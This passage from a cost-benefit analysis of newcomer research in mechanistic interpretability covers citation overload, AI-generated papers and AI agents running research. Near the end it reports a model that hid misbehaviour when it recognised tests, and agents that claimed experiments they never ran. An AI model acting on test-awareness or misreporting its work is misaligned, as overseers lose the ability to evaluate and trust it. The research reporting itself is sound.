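Weak results can also make good ones harder to find. To estimate how often this happens, experts could grade a random sample of old posts without seeing authors' names or vote counts, then count the good ones that hardly anyone used. Rediscoveries are another sign that good results were missed. The MATS participant's early result on linear probes, which anticipated part of AxBench, went largely unnoticed, but nobody has shown that weaker posts were the reason.

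The best-known evidence comes from fields much larger than interpretability. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014, across 241 subjects. They expected a very large number of papers to slow a field down, because overloaded readers rely on work they already know and because too many new ideas compete for attention at once for any to spread through the whole field.

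They compared years in which a subject produced few papers with years in which it produced many:

| Papers published in a year | Year-to-year correlation in the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers | Share of new papers that disrupt earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 49% |
| 10,000 | not given | 27% |
| 100,000 | 0.74 | 13% |

A higher correlation means the ranking changes less from year to year. A paper counts as disruptive if later researchers tend to cite it instead of the work it built on. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

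Part of the difference may come from age, because fields tend to grow as they mature. In the *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans control for the calendar year and for differences between subjects. With those controls, a tenfold increase in papers is associated with a correlation only 0.09 higher, about as much as 15 extra years would add. A hundredfold increase is associated with a correlation 0.18 higher, a little over a third of the gap in the table. They also say they can't rule out other causes.

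Mechanistic interpretability was probably too small for this effect. Newcomers did about 400 projects over three years, or roughly 130 a year, and many never became papers. Even with everything professionals published, the field was closer to the top row of the table than the bottom. Chu and Evans studied whole disciplines and large subfields, and they accept that progress may now happen at lower levels that they could not examine.

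Even a small field can produce more than its members can read. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) describes a simulated community whose members can each read 120 papers and cite 40. When the literature grew from 200 papers to 800, the correlation between a paper's quality and its citations fell from 0.95 to 0.74. But the most-cited papers changed more often, the opposite of what Chu and Evans found. The simulation makes it plausible that a few hundred extra posts could cause readers to miss some good ones, but its figures depend on how much people are assumed to read.

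Interpretability researchers concentrated heavily on one method, sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Anthropic's results and free tools from large companies explain this better than weak newcomer posts, which probably had little to do with it.

### False confidence among outsiders

If policymakers think researchers can already tell what a model is thinking, they may see less need for regulation. Pollsters could test this by asking officials, before and after they read typical papers or news coverage, what they think interpretability can do. Someone could also search policy documents for claims that the research doesn't support.

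The evidence so far is anecdotal. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie quotes Stephen Casper, the researcher who accused Anthropic of overselling its SAE work. Casper said the work led to a viral claim that interpretability would be solved, and seemed to have led to at least one policy memo that called AI safety advocates silly because mechanistic interpretability had already been solved. Still, a single influential memo could do more harm than hundreds of unread posts.

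In this case, though, the false confidence came from a famous result by a large company. Officials are unlikely to read a hackathon entry, so newcomers could have contributed to it only indirectly, by making the field look busier and more successful than it was.

Many technical experts are sceptical of interpretability research. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, says that people in the field are used to responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal. He discusses six reasons for this, including the lack of clear safety benefits, but none of them is poor work by beginners. He basically wants the field to continue in the same "creative, chaotic way". Weak work could still add to this scepticism if outsiders judge the field by its average paper, but Potts gives no sign that they do.

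### Can failed projects help?

Defenders of the newcomer projects can reply that people ignore most weak work. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* supports this reply by distinguishing publication from acceptance. An invalid finding does little harm if everyone ignores it, but it can waste huge amounts of money and effort if it becomes accepted knowledge, as happened with the mistaken belief that stress causes ulcers. By this reasoning, an error in a prominent paper is far more dangerous than one in an obscure post.

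The reply is mostly right about wrong results, but people have to look at a post before they can ignore it, and they make mistakes when they hurry. A reader who skips everything by unknown authors saves time but misses the occasional good paper from a newcomer. Ignoring weak work this way also hurts the beginners that open entry is supposed to help.

A second defence is that failures show others what not to try. This works only if people publish their failures, and most newcomers probably didn't. Few people left notes on Nanda's public spreadsheet. About a third of the alumni in MATS's survey had published no alignment research, and those who had may have left out their failures. Segerie's friends don't seem to have written up their failed attempt at SAEs. The best-known negative results about SAEs came from professionals at Google DeepMind. Conferences have only recently made more room for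 negative results. *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) reports that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, now formally accepts them as a type of contribution.

Published failures by beginners are also less informative than failures by experts. Suppose an idea has a 20% chance of being sound, and an unsound idea never works. Suppose also that experts get a sound idea to work 80% of the time and beginners 20% of the time. If experts try the idea and fail, the chance that it is sound drops to about 5%. If beginners fail, it drops only to about 17%. If Segerie's friends had published their failure, it might have discouraged people from trying a method that turned out to work.

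Writing up a failure also takes time. Suppose it takes ten hours, and one write-up in ten stops somebody from repeating the project. For a three-week project of 120 hours, the average saving is 12 hours, barely more than the time spent writing. For a six-month project, it is 96 hours. So it makes sense for newcomers to write up long failures carefully, while a line in a shared spreadsheet is probably enough for a failed weekend project.

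The strongest defence is that replication suits beginners. They don't have to invent a question, and they know from the original paper what to expect. The newcomers' SAE work began partly as a replication and helped to correct a mistake in the original method. The universality papers also support this defence, since Wu and colleagues did part of their work at MATS. But that replication took advanced mathematics and an experienced adviser. When a beginner can't reproduce a result, the mistake may be the beginner's. Stander and colleagues were convincing because they offered a better explanation and tested it. Replications by beginners are most useful when a mentor picks a result that many people rely on and checks the work.

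### When papers cost almost nothing to produce

AI can now write a plausible paper much faster than people can check it. Submissions have risen sharply. Hiemstra (2026) reports about 60,000 papers for the 2027 meeting of ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, and shares a post that puts this above the total for all previous years. AI is probably not the only cause, because the field has also grown. But Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?*, links low-quality, AI-assisted work to a decision by arXiv, the largest server for unreviewed papers, to cap how many papers each person can submit. Journals have the same problem. In Marketplace's *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* (2026), journal editor Anna Wexler says it is disheartening to see colleagues submit AI-written articles.

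When projects take less money and time, most of the remaining burden falls on readers. In the earlier example, a project used 0.8 units of money and time and added 0.2 units of noise, while a hit was worth 200 units, so a project needed at least a 0.5% chance of a hit to be worthwhile. If AI reduces the money and time to 0.02 units and the noise stays at 0.2, the minimum falls to 0.11%, and many more ideas are worth trying. But people who ignore the noise they create for readers would run any project with a chance above 0.01%, and projects with a chance between 0.01% and 0.11% leave the field worse off on average.

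AI can also reduce the work of checking papers. ICLR offered authors private feedback from a Google tool before they submitted. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier trial at another conference, 35% of responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Satisfied authors may have been more likely to respond, but a tool like this could catch many mistakes before papers reach reviewers.

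AI is less dependable as a judge. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study in which the most consistent AI reviewer scored each paper ten times and gave identical scores for only 56.5% of them. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) adds that authors who can fool the tool have less reason to improve their work. Human reviewers aren't reliable either, and Voss reports that several of them missed more than 50 invented claims in ICLR submissions.

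Newcomers could suffer most if overwhelmed readers start to rely on famous names. Capping each person's submissions is fairer to newcomers, because it limits people who post many papers but still lets a beginner post a first one.

### Reader hours lost per weak project

No one recorded how many people read the newcomers' work, so this estimate for 2022 to 2024 rests on assumptions. One is that the roughly 285 hackathon, course and spare-time projects were short, and that the other 115 or so, from MATS and individual grants, were longer.

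Assume newcomers posted 40% of their short projects, and that for each post, 200 people spent a minute on the title and summary, 20 skimmed it for ten minutes and two read it closely for an hour. Readers then spent 8.7 hours per post, or an average of 3.5 hours per project, counting those never posted. Assume also that someone spent half an hour judging each project, and that one project in 200 led a later researcher to waste 200 hours.

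I assume newcomers posted 70% of the longer projects, and that each post had three times as many readers as a post about a shorter one. I also assume they submitted half of the longer projects to a workshop or conference, where three reviewers spent three hours each, and that one project in 20 misled a later researcher into wasting 200 hours.

| Hours lost per project | Short project | Longer project |
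|---|---|---|
| Reading | 3.5 | 18.2 |
| Judging and reviewing | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Later work led astray | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Total | 5.0 | 32.7 |

The 400 projects took up about 5,200 hours of other people's time, or 2.7 researcher-years. That is 13 hours per project and about 4% of the hours the newcomers spent. The estimate is slightly too high in one respect, because it counts every project as weak and all the reading as wasted.

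The total rises to about 8 researcher-years if there were three times as many readers and four times as many misled researchers, and falls to about 1 if there were a third as many readers and nobody was misled. The numbers of readers and misled researchers are both guesses, but forum view counts could quickly improve the estimate of readers.

The estimate leaves out false confidence and overlooked good work because nobody knows how much of either the weak projects caused. Either could matter more than the reading time. If weak posts caused people to miss one result that would have saved ten researchers two months each, the field lost another 1.7 researcher-years.

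## Adding up the gains and costs

Net value is the newcomers' share of the value of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and activation steering, the only two successes, minus the resources used by all 400 or so projects. Both amounts are measured in researcher-years.

The projects cost about $3 million to $6 million. At $150,000 per researcher-year, which is nearly twice the Long-Term Future Fund's yearly stipend, that money could have paid for 20 to 40 researcher-years. This figure matters only if the alternative was having no programmes. If the same people had worked in another safety field, they would have needed similar stipends and mentors, learned about as much and written about as many weak posts, so the only loss from choosing interpretability is the research they would have done there.

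### Three calculations

All figures are in researcher-years, apart from the percentages.

| | Unfavourable | Middle | Favourable | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net value of SAEs | −50 | 100 | 1,000 | Guess |
| Newcomers' share of it | 11% | 6% | 11% | Inferred from publication dates |
| Net value of steering | 20 | 200 | 900 | Guess |
| Newcomers' share of it | 1.5% | 4% | 22% | Inferred from dates, with a guessed split |
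| Gain from the two hits | −5 | 14 | 308 | Calculated |
| Training | 6 | 24 | 48 | Guess |
| Research given up, if no programmes | −28 | −12 | −7 | Surveys and guesses |
| Money | −40 | −30 | −20 | Programme figures, guessed conversion |
| Noise | −8 | −3 | −1 | Mostly guesses |
| Net value compared with no programmes | −75 | −7 | 328 | Calculated |
| Research given up in another safety field | −92 | −35 | −18 | Partly counted, guessed productivity |
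| Net value compared with another field | −97 | −21 | 290 | Calculated |

In the middle column, the newcomers get credit for 6% of 100 researcher-years from SAEs and 4% of 200 from steering, a total of 14 researcher-years. Adding 24 for training and subtracting 45 for research given up, money and noise leaves a loss of 7. Compared with the same people working in another field, the result is 14 minus 35, a loss of 21.

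The unfavourable column assumes that SAEs drew researchers away from better work. On that assumption, bringing SAEs forward did harm, so a larger newcomer share in doing so makes the result worse. It also uses the highest estimate of the newcomers' time and assumes they were as productive as ordinary researchers. The favourable column uses the lowest estimate of their time and assumes that a third of them were badly suited to other fields. It also counts everything Turner's team added to steering as a gain from the newcomer effort, because the team might not have existed without MATS. The training figures assume that one in 40, one in ten or one in five of about 80 MATS scholars would otherwise never have worked on AI safety.

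Very little of this comparison is based on measurement. The best figures are the number of MATS scholars, the cost per scholar and the dates of the main papers. Nobody has measured the value of either method.

The value of SAEs probably falls between the low and middle estimates, so the middle column slightly overstates it. But the loss of 7 would disappear if a researcher-year cost more than about $190,000, because the money spent on newcomers would then have bought less ordinary research.

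### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time, while keeping the others at their middle values, shows how much each one matters.

| Input changed | Net value compared with no programmes | Net value compared with another field |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the two methods | −23 to 75 | −37 to 61 |
| Newcomers' share of that value | −17 to 34 | −31 to 20 |
| Newcomers' and mentors' time | −23 to −2 | −78 to −4 |
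| Training | −25 to 17 | no effect |
| Money | −17 to 3 | no effect |
| Noise | −12 to −5 | no effect |

The value of the methods has the widest range in both the first and second comparisons, and a high value would turn either loss into a gain. Among the inputs that can change the result of the comparison with another field, the newcomers' share has the next widest range. Estimates of the newcomers' time also vary widely, but even the lowest leaves a small loss.

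Defenders of hits-based giving could reasonably object that a middle estimate is the wrong test, because a small chance of a very large value can outweigh a likely loss. If both methods have either their middle or their high value, the projects break even when the chance of the high value is about one in twelve compared with running no programmes, or about one in four compared with another field. Any chance of the low values raises both thresholds.

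The high value, though, would require SAEs to reveal serious dangers that simpler tools miss, and steering to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. A chance of one in twelve seems defensible to someone who expects AI systems to become dangerous soon, but one in four is hard to defend given the evidence from AxBench and Google DeepMind's tests.

### The break-even point

At the middle estimates, the two hits have to repay 21 researcher-years if the alternative was no programmes and 35 if it was another field. If both hits have the same value *V* and the same counterfactual share *k*, the break-even value is:

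*V* = cost / (2*k*)

| Counterfactual share | Value needed per hit, against no programmes | Value needed per hit, against another field |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,050 | 1,750 |
| 5% | 210 | 350 |
| 10% | 105 | 175 |
| 25% | 42 | 70 |

A share of 5% is close to the middle estimates. At that share, each hit would have to be worth 350 researcher-years, after subtracting all the work other people put into it, to justify choosing interpretability over another field. That is about 20 years of research by a 17-person team. The middle estimates average 150 researcher-years per hit.

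At those middle values, the same equation puts the share needed at 7% compared with no programmes and about 12% compared with another field. With a useful life of three years, the newcomers would have had to bring both methods forward by about two and a half months in the first case and just over four months in the second.

### The last hundred projects

Both hits came from work done in 2023, so the last hundred projects, most of them from 2024, produced neither. If those hundred projects used a quarter of the resources, stopping before them would have reduced the loss from 7 to 2 compared with running no programmes, and from 21 to 12 compared with using the resources in another field.

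That calculation uses hindsight. For a fairer one, suppose hits grow with the square root of the number of projects, as in the earlier example. If 400 projects produce two hits on average, the last hundred add about 0.27 of a hit. At the middle estimates, a hit adds 7 researcher-years that would not have existed otherwise, so the last hundred projects gain about 2 researcher-years. They give up about 5 if the alternative is no programmes and 9 if it is another field, which leaves a net loss of about 3 or 7.

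Even if the hit rate stayed constant, the late projects would gain only 3.5 researcher-years, and the money or time would still be better spent elsewhere. To break even, each late project would need about a 0.75% chance of a hit in the first comparison or 1.25% in the second, while the average over all 400 projects was 0.5%.

The answer reverses in the favourable case, where each hit adds 154 researcher-years, so 0.27 hits are worth about 41 researcher-years. Someone who believes those figures should think the effort stopped too early. The time saved also depends on which hundred projects a funder cuts. A hundred typical hackathon, course and spare-time projects took only about five newcomer-years, so cutting those would have saved little time.

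### Common mistakes

The most serious mistake is to credit newcomers with the whole value of a success. In the middle column, this raises the gain from 14 researcher-years to 300. People who make this mistake tend to describe how useful SAEs are without mentioning Anthropic's project, or praise steering without mentioning the Harvard team.

Failures are easier to leave out by accident. The newcomers' SAE paper and Turner's language-model paper together probably took about three years of work. Subtracting only those three years from 14 gives a gain of 11 years, but subtracting the time spent on everyone's projects gives a loss. A time estimate taken from a successful project, such as Leech's 190 hours, is a sign of this mistake.

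People can also count training twice, first to argue that newcomers gave up nothing by spending their time this way, and again as a separate benefit. In the middle column, this removes the 12 subtracted for research given up and turns the loss of 7 into a gain of 5. Adding training to the comparison with another field is also wrong. Anyone checking a calculation should look for careers and skills that are counted in two places.

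A method's popularity is easy to count, but it can differ greatly from its benefit. In the low estimate for SAEs, researchers spent 200 researcher-years on follow-on work and got only 150 of benefit, a net loss of 50. Counting all that work as progress would give a gain of 200 instead. A useful check is whether the evidence would look different if the method had been disappointing, and citation counts often would look the same.

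Critics can also double-count losses. If they count everything the newcomers could have done in another field, they can't also count stipends that the same people would have received there. Counting both raises the middle loss from 21 to 51.

### Short trials before long projects

One way to improve these figures is to give up on weak projects sooner. In 2025 Nanda advised beginners to spend no more than a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. After that, he advised working in sprints of one or two weeks and switching projects after each sprint unless the current one is going very well.

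An invented example shows how much time this can save. Suppose two out of 100 ideas would become hits if somebody worked on each for 120 days. Spending 120 days on every idea would take 12,000 working days, or 6,000 per hit.

With stages, each of the 100 ideas first gets three days, for a total of 300. The best 20 get ten more days each, for 200, and the best five of those get another 110 days each, for 550. The total is 1,050 days. If each round of selection keeps a good idea 80% of the time, an average of 1.28 hits survive. That is about 820 days per hit, 86% fewer than without early stopping.

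Selection doesn't have to be nearly that good. Five of the 100 ideas reach the last stage, so picking at random would keep 5% of the hits and take 10,500 days per hit. Staging takes fewer days per hit than running all 100 ideas in full if it keeps more than about 9% of the hits.

But when good ideas are scarce, the total number of hits matters as well as the time spent per hit. Running all 100 projects in full would produce another 0.72 hits for another 10,950 days of work, or about 63 years per extra hit. That is worthwhile if a hit adds more than 63 researcher-years and people can't find more ideas of the same quality. The middle estimate is that a hit adds 7 researcher-years, so they shouldn't run all the projects in full.

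Steering would have passed this kind of selection, because the cheese vector worked on a few mazes almost immediately. SAEs might have been dropped, because Conjecture's early results were encouraging only on artificial data. A weak first result on a real model may come from a fixable mistake, such as a badly chosen penalty, so a trial should test whether an idea shows any promise in a favourable setting.

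Some programmes already selected people in stages. Nanda kept only a third of his trainees after their sprint, while more than half of the winter 2023–24 MATS scholars won places in the extension. MATS research and individual grants took about three-quarters of the newcomers' time, so checking those projects more strictly would save far more time than running fewer hackathons.

### How soon should research prove useful?

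Google DeepMind's interpretability team has adopted a stricter version of this approach. Its paper *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a "proxy task", an objective test that tracks progress towards a goal that matters for safety. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to limit this to two weeks before looking for such a test. The paper also recommends trying the simplest methods first and inventing new ones only when those fail.

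The team's best argument is its experience with SAEs. For much of 2024, it measured progress mainly by how accurately SAEs rebuilt activations and how few features they needed. It now thinks that in the first six months after Anthropic's paper, it learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation readable. It learned much more from practical tests, such as the one on harmful requests.

The team also points to Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model at first showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, partly because it had become good at recognising when it was being tested. After researchers subtracted a steering vector for that recognition, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers only partly understood the model, but they could still repair a safety test that had stopped working.

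One critic objected in 2026 that this approach combines the disadvantages of two kinds of research. Researchers put in the extra effort of studying a model's internals, but others judge their work against methods that ignore the internals and are often simpler. Work survives if it raises a score, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. The critic thinks researchers should commit either to understanding models or to improving results, because those who attempt both will end up neglecting understanding.

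DeepMind's team has partly answered this. It accepts that researchers can overfit to a test, citing a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes that it should lie. A test can also measure understanding directly, for instance by having researchers predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says objective tasks matter because it is very easy to fool yourself, and denies that the team now does only applied work.

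Predictions still can't cover everything, and steering is the critic's best example. In 2023 it was worse than the best rival method at reducing toxicity. Its most valuable use came two years later, when models had learned to recognise tests. A strict demand for early usefulness could have ended the research before models could do this.

SAEs are a better example for DeepMind's side, because researchers spent by far the most time on them after the discovery. A three-week trial can waste only three weeks, while follow-on work on SAEs took an estimated 200 researcher-years. So it makes sense to let newcomers try ideas without first proving them useful, but to ask for a comparison with simple baselines before many people build on the result.

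### When AI agents run the small projects

AI agents can now do much of the work in a short research project. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish research tasks assigned by the company's staff. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so better models may not explain all of the improvement.

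Most of Nanda's throwaway projects are longer than that. But doubling the length of the task reduced success by only about a quarter. If every further doubling had the same effect, agents would finish about a fifth of three-day projects on their own. Success rates also differ between tasks, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

Agents do best when a computer can score the result. Anthropic gave nine Claude agents the task of training a strong model with help from a weaker one. In seven days, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's full ability. The agents closed 97% after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Anthropic notes that most alignment research has no such score. The Decoder reports that the gain disappeared in production,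 so a good score did not guarantee a useful method.

At $22 an hour, a 24-hour project costs about $530, so a thousand would cost $530,000, or 3.5 researcher-years at the earlier conversion. Checking them might add another year, since *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) found that people took an average of 2.2 hours to check a piece of interpretability research. Assuming a hit is worth 7 researcher-years, the thousand projects would justify their cost if each had about a 0.07% chance of producing one, less than a tenth of the chance the last hundred newcomer projects needed.

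This advantage shrinks if everyone has the same agents. A discovery that once came two months early might then come only two weeks early, because another team would soon run the same experiment. That would reduce the counterfactual share from about 5% to 1% and raise the required chance of a hit to about 0.3%. Cheap experiments are most valuable to someone with a question that other people aren't already asking.

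Agents are still weaker at interpretability than at many other kinds of research. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to find which of 131,072 SAE features best matched a concept, such as Portuguese text. The best agent scored 65.8 overall, against 85.6 for features chosen by experts. The top agent score was close to the experts' for finding features that responded only to the right text (92.9 against 98.9), but much lower for finding features that could steer the model (31.5 against 57.8). Agents often designed sensible experiments but misread the measurements. The test did not include OpenAI's later GPT-6 models.

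*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that current interpretability tools, including some that answer questions about activations, don't clearly help interpretability agents either. An agent may learn as much just by talking to the model it is studying.

It is also hard to tell how good the agents are. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on six tasks that people had already analysed, where it had to explain what individual parts of four language models do. Its explanations matched the published ones fairly well, though not consistently. But the agent's underlying model seemed to have memorised at least one of the answers, and could guess others. The agent designed its own experiments, yet it did not consistently do better than a model given a fixed set of results. Some of the human answers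 were doubtful too. Researchers had labelled one component as attending to the previous word or word piece, but it attended most strongly there in only 42% of 150 examples.

Checking becomes more important as agents produce more projects. Bai and colleagues examined 30 interpretability projects, 20 by agents and ten by people. More than 90% failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed a check of whether their claims were consistent with their methods. A project could fail a check just because a software package was missing, so most of the conclusions could still be right. An automated checker that could run the code found 67 of the 87 problems that people had found, plus 51 they had missed. When it didn't run the code, its results matched people's much less often.

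The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes agents that claimed to have run experiments that weren't in their code. The speaker argues that automation won't advance the field unless researchers partly automate evaluation too, but says they still lack tools to check the automated evaluators. Experts in mathematics face a similar problem. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three AI-written manuscripts because of a sign error a day after publishing them, and revised 14 others the same day. OpenAI's researchers complained about agents' research judgment and "AI slop".

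For newcomers, this shifts the useful work from running experiments to choosing questions and checking answers, which are harder for a beginner. It also puts their training at risk. Nanda encourages beginners to use AI heavily, but tells them to write code themselves while learning a new tool and to redo important experiments by hand if AI wrote most of the code. In the middle calculation, training was worth 24 researcher-years and the newcomers' share of the two hits was worth 14. A programme that let agents do all the small projects could run many more of them but lose the training, which was the larger benefit.
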